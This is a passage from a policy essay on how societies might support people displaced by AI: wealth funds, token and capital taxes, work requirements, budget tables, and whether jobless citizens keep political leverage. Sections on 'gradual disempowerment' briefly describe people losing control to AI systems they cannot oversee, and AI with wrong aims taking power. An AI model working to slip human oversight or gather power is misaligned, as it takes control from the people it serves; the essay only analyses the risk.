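Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer thinks that fixed cash payments are enough on their own. In a May 2026 interview that Knight summarises, he preferred a public wealth fund, which would give citizens a stake in AI's profits, or "universal basic compute", a share of the computing capacity that AI runs on. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026) reports that he had called for taxes on robots and a national wealth fund a month earlier. CSIS adds that assets matter as well as income, because a family that goes without a salary for years may spend its savings and pension, and would then be poorer even after finding work.

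Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, suggests a fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays every citizen a yearly dividend. The size of the dividend would depend on profits and on how much of them the fund's managers decided to pay out.

Anthropic instead proposes expanding the individual investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth. It would extend them to young adults, then to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and finally to everyone of working age. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, and people could draw on them for retraining or moving house. Anthropic wants to start now because investments take years to grow, but it acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

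In June President Donald Trump suggested a looser arrangement. He told reporters that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and predicted that the public would become very rich, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies could stop giving whenever they wished, unless a law required them to continue.

### Where the money would come from

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, so heavy job losses would cut tax receipts just as more people needed help. A Brookings paper on tax policy warns that even modest displacement could strain public finances. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

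(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of national income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40% and 18% when it is 80%.

One alternative is to tax capital, through profits, capital gains or wealth. Owners can move capital, or the profits they report, to a country with lower taxes, so most economists who favour these taxes want governments to coordinate. A tax on land avoids this problem because nobody can move land. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption for the period when labour's share of income has fallen but people still consume most of what the economy produces, because a steady consumption tax does not discourage investment. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they pay a larger share of it in tax. If AI systems came to use much of the output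 themselves, governments would have to tax capital directly.

A windfall tax takes part of a company's profit above a normal return. Suppose a company has invested $100 billion, the law treats a 10% return as normal, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. A 50% windfall tax would apply to the $40 billion above the normal $10 billion and raise $20 billion. The tax does not affect ordinary investment, but it raises nothing while AI companies are losing money, even if their customers are already dismissing staff. The Texas congressman Greg Casar argues for a tax on AI use for this reason. He would charge AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. He also hopes the tax would save jobs, because "we currently tax wages but not AI".

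Irwin and colleagues propose a more precise version, the token tax. Providers bill customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar on the bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax. The money would go to the country where the customer is, which would help countries that use AI but have no data centres. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that buy AI as an input. That makes the tax a much weaker response to job losses, because a firm that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay nothing, while a household using a chatbot would pay.

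### What a model of full automation implies

Growiec and colleagues compared these taxes in a simple model of the economy. Production needs physical capital, such as machines, robots and computer chips, and it needs thinking, which people or AI can supply. Income goes mostly to whichever input is scarce. As long as some essential tasks require a person, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful because software is easy to copy, and the hardware it runs on becomes the scarce input. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares of labour and AI software approach zero.

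On these assumptions, a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because even fewer people own AI than own other capital. Later it would raise little, because there would be little software income left to tax. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the hardware and its returns would keep reducing inequality. One is a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Another is "universal basic capital", in which every citizen holds an equal share of capital that they cannot sell. State permits to build robots and chips, with the proceeds going to citizens, would work much like a capital tax and be harder to evade.

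Suppose one person receives $200,000 from capital and another receives nothing. A 50% tax with the revenue shared equally would leave them with $150,000 and $50,000. Universal basic capital could produce the same incomes by giving the second person a quarter of the capital. Growiec and colleagues think the capital approach would last better, because under a tax the owners keep their property and have a strong incentive to hide income or lobby for smaller payments.

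The model ranks policies without estimating how large they should be. It measures inequality, so it does not show whether the poorest could live on what they received. It also assumes that AI remains under human control. It is harder to apply to countries that own little of the technology, since part of the income from AI used there would go to foreign owners before the government could share it out.

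### One budget

The cost of a universal payment is the annual amount multiplied by the number of adults. The figures below are for the United States and assume 270 million adults, a workforce of 170 million and a GDP of $32 trillion, all rounded.

| Payment | Recipients | Annual cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month to the unemployed, at 10% unemployment | 17 million | $0.2 trillion | 0.6% |
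| $1,000 a month to every adult | 270 million | $3.2 trillion | 10% |
| $2,500 a month to every adult | 270 million | $8.1 trillion | 25% |

English poor relief, by comparison, peaked at 2.7% of GDP in 1818–20. A payment of $12,000 a year would leave someone living alone with no other income below the official poverty line of about $16,000. The net cost would be lower than the table shows, because well-paid people would return much of their payment in tax and the government could drop some existing benefits.

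A 10% token tax would pay for the middle row only if Americans spent $32 trillion a year on AI, which is the whole of GDP. A public wealth fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $81 trillion, or two and a half years of national output. If capital receives 40% of national income, an extra tax of about 25% on that income would be enough, provided owners did not move or hide the income. If AI doubled output and raised capital's share to 80%, the extra tax would be only about 6%. So a generous basic income would be very expensive in the economy of 2026 but fairly cheap in the one Musk and Amodei expect. If Congress kept total payments at 10% of GDP, the monthly payment would double along with output, to $2,000.

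### Amount and control

Public debate tends to concentrate on how much people would receive, but payments also differ in who controls them. A large payment can depend entirely on a company or the government of the day, and recipients can help run the body that provides a small one. Musk's proposal would pay the most, but it includes the least information about who would be in charge.

| Proposal | How much is paid | Who controls it |
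|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance today | Part of the old wage, for a limited time | State governments, within federal rules |
| Retention credits | The worker's normal wage | Congress sets the credit; employers choose whom to keep |
| Wage insurance | Part of the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to a cap | Congress |
| Hertel-Fernandez's Solidarity Insurance | Jobless benefits and retraining | Unions, under powers the government could withdraw |
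| Anthropic's basic needs relief | Enough for food, housing and health care | Congress sets it; officials judge whether new entrants have searched for work |
| Basic income from taxes | Any amount; $1,000 a month per adult costs 10% of US GDP | Whoever holds a majority in the legislature |
| Public wealth fund | A dividend that depends on profits, and probably small at first | The fund's managers and the politicians who appoint them |
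| Individual capital accounts | Little for years, then more if the investments grow | The holder owns the balance; Congress sets the contributions and the rules for withdrawal |
| Universal basic capital | An equal share of the return on capital | Citizens own shares they cannot sell; the law defines what the shares entitle them to |
| Musk's universal high income | "High", with no figure | Unspecified |
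| Companies "giving back" | Whatever the companies offer | The companies |

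## Is there a case for low support when paid work is scarce?

The reformers of 1834 made relief unpleasant so that people who could work would choose to. Economists have since worked out that this reasoning holds only when there are jobs that claimants could take and that pay enough to live on, so it weakens as paid work disappears. Other reasons for keeping support low do not depend on incentives, and some of them hold up better, at least while many people still have jobs.

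### Hardship as a filter

A government that wants to help people who cannot earn much may be unable to tell them apart from people who could. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that hardship could separate the two groups. They call a burden that people must bear to qualify, and that benefits nobody, an "ordeal". Suppose relief is worth 100 units to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal with a burden of 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. Economists call this screening, because people who do not need the help choose not to claim it.

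An ordeal screens claimants best when it is light for people in need and heavy for everybody else. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a Medicaid rule that covered a sick girl's care only if she stayed in hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule was little burden to them. But the girl, who had viral encephalitis, wanted to go home, and President Ronald Reagan had the requirement waived. Menial work for low pay can also act as an ordeal. It is little burden to somebody with no better use for the time, but it stops an impostor from earning money in secret.

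Screening can even make the poor better off. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example with two people, one who can earn 2 an hour and one who can earn 1. The government taxes the better earner to help the other, but it sees only their incomes, so if it pays too much, the better earner will work less and claim the payment too. The largest payment that avoids this is 1.25. Left to choose, the poorer person would earn about 4.4. If recipients may earn no more than 3.6, posing as poor becomes less attractive and the payment can rise to 1.575. The poorer person then has less money but more free time, and is better off overall. This depends on the government passing its savings on to the people who accept the restriction, whereas in 1834 Parliament wanted the savings for ratepayers.

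An ordeal can also keep out the people a programme is meant to help. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, notes that a rich person loses more money by queuing for an hour, but a poor person may lose more wellbeing. Where villagers had to apply in person for a cash programme, recipients were poorer than where officials enrolled households automatically, so a small ordeal helped. Moving the application site further away deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions.

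### Work as the test

Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, model a government that wants everybody to reach a minimum income as cheaply as possible. If officials knew what each person could earn, they would never require work. They would pay each poor person the difference between their earnings and the minimum, because compulsory work would only take up hours in which that person could have earned part of the minimum. A work test can be useful when officials don't know what people could earn. People who could earn a good wage lose more from each hour of compulsory work, so a long enough requirement persuades them not to claim.

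If officials cannot see people's earnings either, Besley and Coate show that the test is certain to be the cheaper option when

poor person's wage < (1 − share of the group who are poor) × better earner's wage

With wages of 4 and 10, a work test is sure to save money as long as fewer than 60% of the group are poor. If AI pushed more people into low-wage work, the saving would be less certain, and if everybody were poor, the test would have nobody to screen out. Lower wages for the poor would have the opposite effect, because compulsory work would then cost them less in lost earnings. If half of the group could earn almost nothing while the other half still earned 10, a work test would cost less than paying everyone.

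There is a real argument for a work test when AI has displaced only some people, but it is much weaker where the government can see earnings, as governments in rich countries mostly can. Someone who earns too much to qualify could then claim only by cutting their own income, which is itself a deterrent. The government could also pay everybody and recover the money from high earners through tax, though this would require higher tax rates.

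Besley and Coate also point out that people with bad backs or mental illness may be unable to do the work and so fail the test, and that officials may not recognise their condition. People who are poor because they find work unusually hard to bear would be among the first to give up the relief.

### Hardship as a spur

The prospect of hardship can also make people try harder to avoid needing relief. In Besley and Coate's version of this deterrent argument, effort early in life, such as studying to finish school, raises a person's chance of earning a good wage. Generous relief narrows the gap between success and failure, so people make less effort and more of them end up poor. A work requirement widens the gap again, but only if it takes up more hours than poor people would otherwise have worked. A shorter one replaces private work with public work and makes relief more expensive. The cheapest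 programme therefore has either no work requirement or one so heavy that claimants are barely better off than they would be without relief.

Besley and Coate think this matches the logic of the workhouse, and note that by many accounts the workhouse was so harsh that some of the poor refused it and stayed poor. The argument also works only if effort improves people's prospects. If AI left most people with little chance of a well-paid job however hard they studied, the threat of harsh relief would give them little reason to study. The argument also defines poverty by income alone. A government that cared how well people lived would have to compensate the poor for the misery it had imposed on them, and Besley and Coate conclude that this would undo the deterrent.

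### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a single job offer. Somebody takes the job if

wage − effort ≥ benefit − hardship

Effort here means the amount of money that would just make up for the trouble of working, and hardship means the amount that would make up for the unpleasantness of relief.

Suppose the wage is 10, the effort of working is equivalent to losing 2, the benefit is 7, and a person needs 6 to live. The job is worth 8 to her and relief is worth 7, so she takes the job even if relief involves no hardship. If the government raised the benefit to 9, it would have to attach a hardship of at least 1 to relief to keep her in work. In this example, relief can satisfy less eligibility and still give her a tolerable life.

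If the wage falls to 4, the job is worth only 2, so relief must be worth no more than 2. The government could cut the benefit from 7 to 2, a third of what she needs to live. Or it could keep paying 7 and attach a hardship of 5, so that she would have enough to eat but feel no better off than someone living on 2. If either policy pushed her into the job, the wage of 4 would still be less than she needs to live.

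| Wage | Most that relief can be worth without drawing people from the job | Compared with subsistence of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 above |
| 8 | 6 | Equal |
| 4 | 2 | 4 below |
| No job offer | No limit | Does not apply |

Below a wage of 8, no relief can be worth enough to live on and still look worse than the job.

In the last case she has no job offer, so she compares relief with having nothing. She accepts a benefit of 7 with or without a hardship of 5, so the hardship leaves her 5 worse off without changing what she does. If the hardship rose above 7, she would stop claiming, and the number of people on relief would fall without anybody having found work.

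Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour "economically redundant" when its wage falls below the cost of keeping the worker alive. This could happen even if the economy still needed people. They imagine an economy where somebody has to switch on the machines every morning, but any further worker would add less than the cost of feeding him. People whose wage and other income together fall short of subsistence cannot survive. In the example, a woman on a wage of 4 would need at least 2 from another source. If her other income were larger, it could be best for her not to work at all, because her work would produce little and take up her free time.

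### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages could fall that far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a person can. They treat work as a set of small tasks, from simple to complex, and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. It also raises output and investment in machines, which makes those tasks more valuable. Wages keep rising if investment keeps up with automation. If automation gets too far ahead, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and wages fall to that level even though people still do some tasks that machines cannot.

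| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Automation at a steady pace, much like the past century | They rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Full automation within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | They collapse early and begin to recover around year 9 |

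With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, equivalent to a fall from 10 to 3.6 in the worked example. In their 20-year scenario, output grows by 18% a year after full automation. So deterrence would stop working just as support became easier to afford.

The model has a single typical person who owns all the capital, so it can't be used to work out who would receive the extra output. The collapse is also avoidable in the model if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for humans, such as priest and judge. Wages could then keep growing even when machines were able to do everything.

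### What work requirements do now

Modern work requirements operate where jobs are available, which should help them work. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to take Medicaid away from people who did not meet a work requirement. People aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering, at first only through a website. Anyone who did not meet the requirement for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

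Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states before and after Arkansas introduced its Medicaid work requirement. The share of Arkansans in the affected age group without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not increase. More than 95% of the people the rule covered already met it or should have been exempt, so it could push very few people into work. Many did not know about the rule or failed to report their hours, and most of those who lost coverage should have kept it.

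Georgia extended Medicaid in 2023 to poor adults who could show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. After eighteen months, about 6,500 people had enrolled, roughly a quarter of the number the state had expected in the first year. Congress nevertheless passed a similar national rule in 2025. From January 2027, most states must apply it to adults who gained Medicaid when states widened eligibility. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the national rule would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034.

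A study of SNAP, the federal food benefit, found a similar result. Adults without children can usually draw SNAP for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month. Colin Gray and colleagues used records from Virginia to compare people just below and just above the age at which the limit ended. The rule cut participation by about half among those it covered, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out. Employment did not clearly rise. In 2025 Congress extended the rule to people up to age 64 and to parents whose children were all 14 or older.

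The best evidence for work requirements comes from the 1990s, when the research organisation MDRC ran randomised trials of eleven American cash welfare programmes that made parents, mostly single mothers, look for work or train. Nearly all the programmes raised employment and earnings in the first two years. By the fifth year most of the gains had faded, largely because parents in the comparison groups had found jobs too. Family incomes barely changed, since benefits fell as earnings rose. So requirements can move people into work sooner when employers are hiring, but in these trials they did little to reduce poverty.

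In Britain, officials can stop part of a claimant's benefit for missing an appointment or not looking hard enough for work. This penalty is called a sanction. From 2012 a sanction could last up to three years, until ministers cut the maximum to six months in 2019. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2016 that sanctions abroad had moved some people into jobs, often worse paid, and others off benefits without work. A government study of Universal Credit, released in 2023, found that sanctioned claimants moved into better-paid work more slowly and earned less when they did. The study covers people who received a sanction, so it does not show how many others looked harder for work to avoid one.

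### Limited revenue

A government may have to keep support low because it cannot raise enough money. Job losses would reduce wage tax revenue while claims grew, much as the tax base for poor relief shrank in Lancashire during the cotton famine. A state that promised high payments funded by wage taxes would have to borrow or break its promise.

Governments could tax consumption and later AI capital instead, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In their simplest model, the capital tax is about 4% a year. They add that the main drawback of redistribution today is that it discourages work, and that this drawback shrinks as labour matters less to the economy. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* likewise argues that there is less reason to keep benefits low when work is worth less and output is higher.

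Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers fears about the tax base overstated and opposes changing taxes in advance. If that is right, wage taxes will keep coming in and governments will not need to keep support low for lack of revenue, though the usual worry that support discourages work will remain.

A shortage of revenue justifies smaller payments, but it does not justify making support deliberately unpleasant, because that adds to the expense. Poor Law guardians found that keeping people in the workhouse cost more than outdoor relief. Until new taxes bring in revenue, a government could reasonably start with a modest payment and raise it as output grows.

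### Jobs that still need people

Full automation may take a long time. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if replacing a worker in the hardest job cost $1 billion, and that cost halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to fall to $1,000. Until then, somebody would still have to look after old people and mend pipes, and some of the people doing these jobs would stop if support were generous enough. If wages later recovered, as in Korinek and Suh's burst scenario, employers would need workers who had lost skills during years out of work.

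A government can keep such jobs attractive without causing hardship. The worked example assumed that anyone who took a job lost the whole benefit. Suppose instead that everybody receives 6, whether or not they work. The woman who can earn 4 would have 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 with the job and 6 without it, so she would take it. If the government withdrew half of each unit she earned, she would have 6 + 2 − 2 = 6, and she would gain nothing by taking the job. How quickly support falls as earnings rise can therefore matter as much as its level. Besley and Coate accept that subsidising earnings would weaken both of their arguments for work tests.

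This solution costs more because it pays people in work as well as people out of work. People with a higher income also value their free time more, so employers would have to offer more for unpleasant jobs. Korinek and Juelfs welcome this because it would raise wages and improve conditions. They add that benefit cuts do the opposite by forcing more people to compete for work, which benefits owners of capital. But care home residents would be worse off if their home could not find staff at a price they could pay.

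The case for low support depends on whether employers can fill their vacancies. If nursing posts stay empty even as pay rises, lower support might bring in some staff. But if dozens of people apply for every post, pushing one more person to apply mostly changes who gets it. Low support could also eliminate some of the remaining jobs. Korinek and Juelfs point out that nostalgic jobs survive only if people have enough income to pay for human services.

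### Taxpayers and newcomers

As long as most people still work, their taxes would pay for the free time of those who do not, and many would think this unfair even if it discouraged no one from working. A programme that taxpayers resent may not last, so some advocates of a basic income for a world without work, including the economist Daniel Susskind, would ask recipients to contribute to society in return. Such a condition might persuade taxpayers to accept larger payments to recipients, just as Nixon hoped his work rule would calm opponents of a guaranteed income.

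Somebody would have to decide what counted as a contribution. Korinek and Juelfs object that people disagree deeply about this, and that letting some impose their view on others conflicts with liberal principles. In Arkansas, having to report hours also excluded some people who had done the work. Taxpayers seem readier to support people they do not expect to work, such as pensioners, so their objections might fade as jobs visibly ran out. And if most income came from capital, many taxpayers would not be working for their income either. The fairness argument is therefore most persuasive early in a transition, when recipients could still fill vacancies.

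Generous support might also attract people from poorer countries. The Argument's essay expects hostility to immigration to surge if there is no demand for labour. Today, it argues, an immigrant who works can benefit both himself and his new country, but if there were no work for him, supporting him would only move money from voters to somebody who could not vote.

Lowering payments for everyone would be a clumsy way to deter migration, because a country could instead require newcomers to live there for several years before claiming, and leave its citizens' support alone. Low payments might not deter many people anyway. According to the essay, automation could stop poor countries from growing rich through factories with cheap labour, as others have done, and people with no prospects at home might move for even a meagre income. A residence rule would protect citizens' support but leave the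 people it excluded worse off, much as parishes before 1834 shifted the cost of relief onto others by removing newcomers.

### What work gives people besides pay

Losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost income would explain, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in the year it happened, and still 11% more likely 20 years later, although Denmark has a strong welfare system. Work can give people status, daily structure and purpose. On this view, support that let people drift out of work could harm them even if it paid well.

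But the evidence does not show that generous payments make most people give up work. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, though some took longer holidays or worked shorter hours. Unlike these winners, many displaced workers would have no job to keep.

Low support also seems to make job loss more harmful. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who had stronger safety nets. Attitudes to work also differ, so safety nets may explain only part of the gap. Comparisons between American states are more persuasive, and suggest that higher unemployment benefits reduce the effect of job loss on suicide risk.

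If work itself is good for people, governments have a reason to offer it. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on conservation projects during the Depression. One study found that taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them during a transition, and would subsidise work if it benefited others or if people underestimated its value to themselves. In the long run they expect society to find better ways of providing these benefits. Volunteering may be one, since older people who do as little as an hour or two a week report better health and more purpose.

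Most people who chose to retire live happily without work, though retirement can speed up mental decline. But they have usually finished a career, so they may be a poor guide to how a 25-year-old would fare. Better evidence comes from a German study of people who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. Their satisfaction with life rose significantly when they became pensioners, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. Chan and colleagues infer that part of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectation that an able-bodied adult should have a job. A work requirement turns that expectation into a legal duty, even for people whom no employer will hire.

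## Would citizens keep bargaining power if their work were not needed?

Farm labourers in 1834 had almost no political power, but farmers needed them at harvest. People who lost their work to AI could vote, sue the government and organise openly, but employers and the state might no longer depend on them. Several researchers expect that people in that position would gradually lose the ability to win or keep good support, however rich the economy became.

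### Why dependence matters

Governments get much of their money from people who work. Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* A government funded this way has a selfish reason to want healthy, educated citizens. Suppose a year of school costs it $15,000 and raises the tax the pupil will pay over a lifetime by $20,000. The government comes out $5,000 ahead even if it cares nothing for the child. If the pupil will never earn a wage, the government loses the full $15,000 and will pay it only if voters insist or its leaders are kind.

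*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which people influence institutions. They do so deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and without trying because firms and states cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to underrate because no society has ever lacked it.

AI could weaken citizens' bargaining power throughout the state. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, so governments would depend less on workers for revenue. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that relies on them cannot treat their families too badly. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would not impose these limits. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law, and AI could take over much of that work too. This could happen without anyone planning it,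 because a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to cheaper rivals, and a state that adopted AI slowly would fall behind others. People might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but lose control over decisions. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many cannot afford necessities even as the economy booms.

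Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those institutions' hold on power. If AI brought in the money, schools and benefits would be costs without a return. Competition between countries would make this worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that let them reinvest.

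In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) starts from the theory that elites made concessions because they feared unrest. He notes that strikes and riots threatened production as well as elites' safety. He argues that owners of AI and robots would have little production for workers to disrupt, so they would have no incentive to support a basic income. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. The family used to pay tax on its sales, profits and workers' wages, but now it buys and sells almost nothing, so there is little to tax.

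A loss of revenue on that scale is a long way off, if it ever comes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union and finds that automation would raise tax receipts, but by less than it would raise output, because income would shift to lightly taxed capital. Governments would then have more money, and more of it would come from owners of capital.

### Who would hold power instead

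Kulveit and colleagues think everybody, including the owners of AI companies, could lose control if people handed more and more decisions to AI systems they could not properly oversee. Drago and Laine expect power to stay with the people who run states and AI companies, at least for a while. Carvalho expects power to go to a small elite in what he calls the "AI complex", a partnership between the leading AI companies and the security services. But he thinks democracy could fail even if AI were cheap and many firms sold it, because the rich would no longer need workers.

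They also disagree about how likely this is. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine say theirs will happen unless people change the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, doubts that humans as a whole would lose power unless the AI systems themselves had the wrong aims. It argues that people would still own the AI and receive its income, and that governments could tax away more than half of any wages AI systems somehow earned. The reply accepts that power could become concentrated among owners, executives and officials. That is a reasonable correction about who would rule, but it gives little reassurance to someone with no job and no shares. The reply also argues that the change would be gradual,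 so people could deal with problems as they appeared. This holds only if they noticed the problems while they could still force a change.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil. Rising incomes usually go with more democracy, and Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, asked why this effect seemed weaker when the income came from oil. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross judged that there was robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some kinds of corruption. A government that does not need to tax its people has less reason to give them a say, and it can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

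The link between oil dependence and bad government may not be causal. Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries, leaving it both dependent on oil and badly governed. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time instead of comparing countries with one another. They found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy or hold back transitions to it.

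Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which begin in 1800. In *The Big Oil Change*, they accept that there may have been no oil curse before the 1970s but find a pronounced one since about 1980. They argue that it emerged because governments in developing countries captured oil profits in the 1970s that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, a government that collected large sums from AI companies at home could come to resemble an oil state, while one whose citizens paid foreign companies for AI would have less tax from wages and nothing to replace it.

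Most of this evidence concerns how long dictatorships last, not whether democracies collapse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that Norway, Canada and Denmark are stable democracies with large oil industries. It also cites work by Thad Dunning showing that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Britain and the United States would therefore start from a much better position than most oil states did.

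Living standards in undemocratic oil states also vary widely. According to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that The Intelligence Curse quotes, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues therefore describe Oman poorly when they group it with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as states that neglect their people and where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt and keep the money when they feel safe. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people for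 long, because a ruler with AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and go back to repression.

Norway invests its oil income in a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. It had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Only about 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, and most Norwegians work and pay tax, so their government still needs them. Norway is evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall, but no oil state has tested what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens. Even oil-rich dictatorships need people to pump the oil, guard it and run the ministries. Their rulers also have a reason to educate people because the oil may run out, whereas AI would not.

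### Votes and courts

People who do not work can be politically powerful. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that mostly agrees with Drago and Laine's fears, but says that retired people may be the most powerful group in every Western country. It suggests that the people with the jobs and the guns accept this because they do not want chaos. Unemployed people also had political power in 1935, when their protests stopped benefit cuts.

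Pensioners and the unemployed have always been a minority, and they have had children, neighbours and former colleagues who worked. If most voters were out of work, they would win elections more easily, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear from them. Courts and constitutions have a similar weakness, because a judgment against the government takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers obey it.

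Formal rights can also survive after the power behind them has gone. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. He adds that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections but missed most of the new industrial wealth. They lost their privileges slowly, however, and still had extra votes in elections for Poor Law guardians in the 1890s. Britain's paupers lost influence more quickly in 1926, when ministers took over boards of guardians that paupers had helped to elect.

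Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, has a similar worry. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, she says that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A small group with a vast AI workforce might get round them before a court or parliament could react. Elections would then matter less, though there would be no coup. Politicians could also lose control if they relied on AI to draft laws too complicated for them to check.

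*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that *The Intelligence Curse* draws on, still calls democracy the best thing in people's favour, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population live in liberal democracies. It advises those who do to secure good treatment while they have leverage, and to make sure they have good reason to expect that treatment to last.

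Carvalho proposes two ways to strengthen democracy. He would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and many countries choose juries. These legislators would represent ordinary people better and would not owe their seats to donors, though they might be less expert. He would also have competition regulators look at who controls the economy as a whole, as well as each firm's share of its market. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion, has it buy 51% of ten smaller companies, and repeats the step once. The investor then controls businesses worth $300 billion, having paid for about $90 billion of them. The owners could already lobby the political system that would have to approve both reforms, and Carvalho expects the AI industry to resist.

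### Could voters act in time?

Voters might act before they lose their leverage. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026, Hall predicts that Americans shut out of a booming economy would be furious and "may well stop the boom from arriving at all". He found no real backlash yet. No more than 1% of people in a recent Fox News poll named AI as the country's most important issue. He expects a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI.

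Hall admits that the two-point threshold is a guess. He bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. Those estimates come mostly from periods when output and jobs fell together, and a jobless boom might affect votes differently. Hall also cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, so a wave of layoffs would also affect the votes of laid-off workers' friends and relatives who still have jobs.

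A backlash at that point would come early. If American unemployment rose by two points from its level in October 2026, about 94% of the workforce would still have jobs, pay taxes and be able to strike. This is the best reason to doubt that citizens would do nothing while they became powerless. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies have provoked. Resistance may even begin before the technology arrives, because people react to what they expect it to do.

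The early warning might not come, though, because people who gave up looking for work would drop out of the unemployment figures. Voters could also demand the wrong things. Hall expects calls to ban AI in particular industries and to require workers' consent to automation. Such measures would delay displacement without providing an income for people who lost their jobs anyway, and a country that adopted them alone would still have to compete with others.

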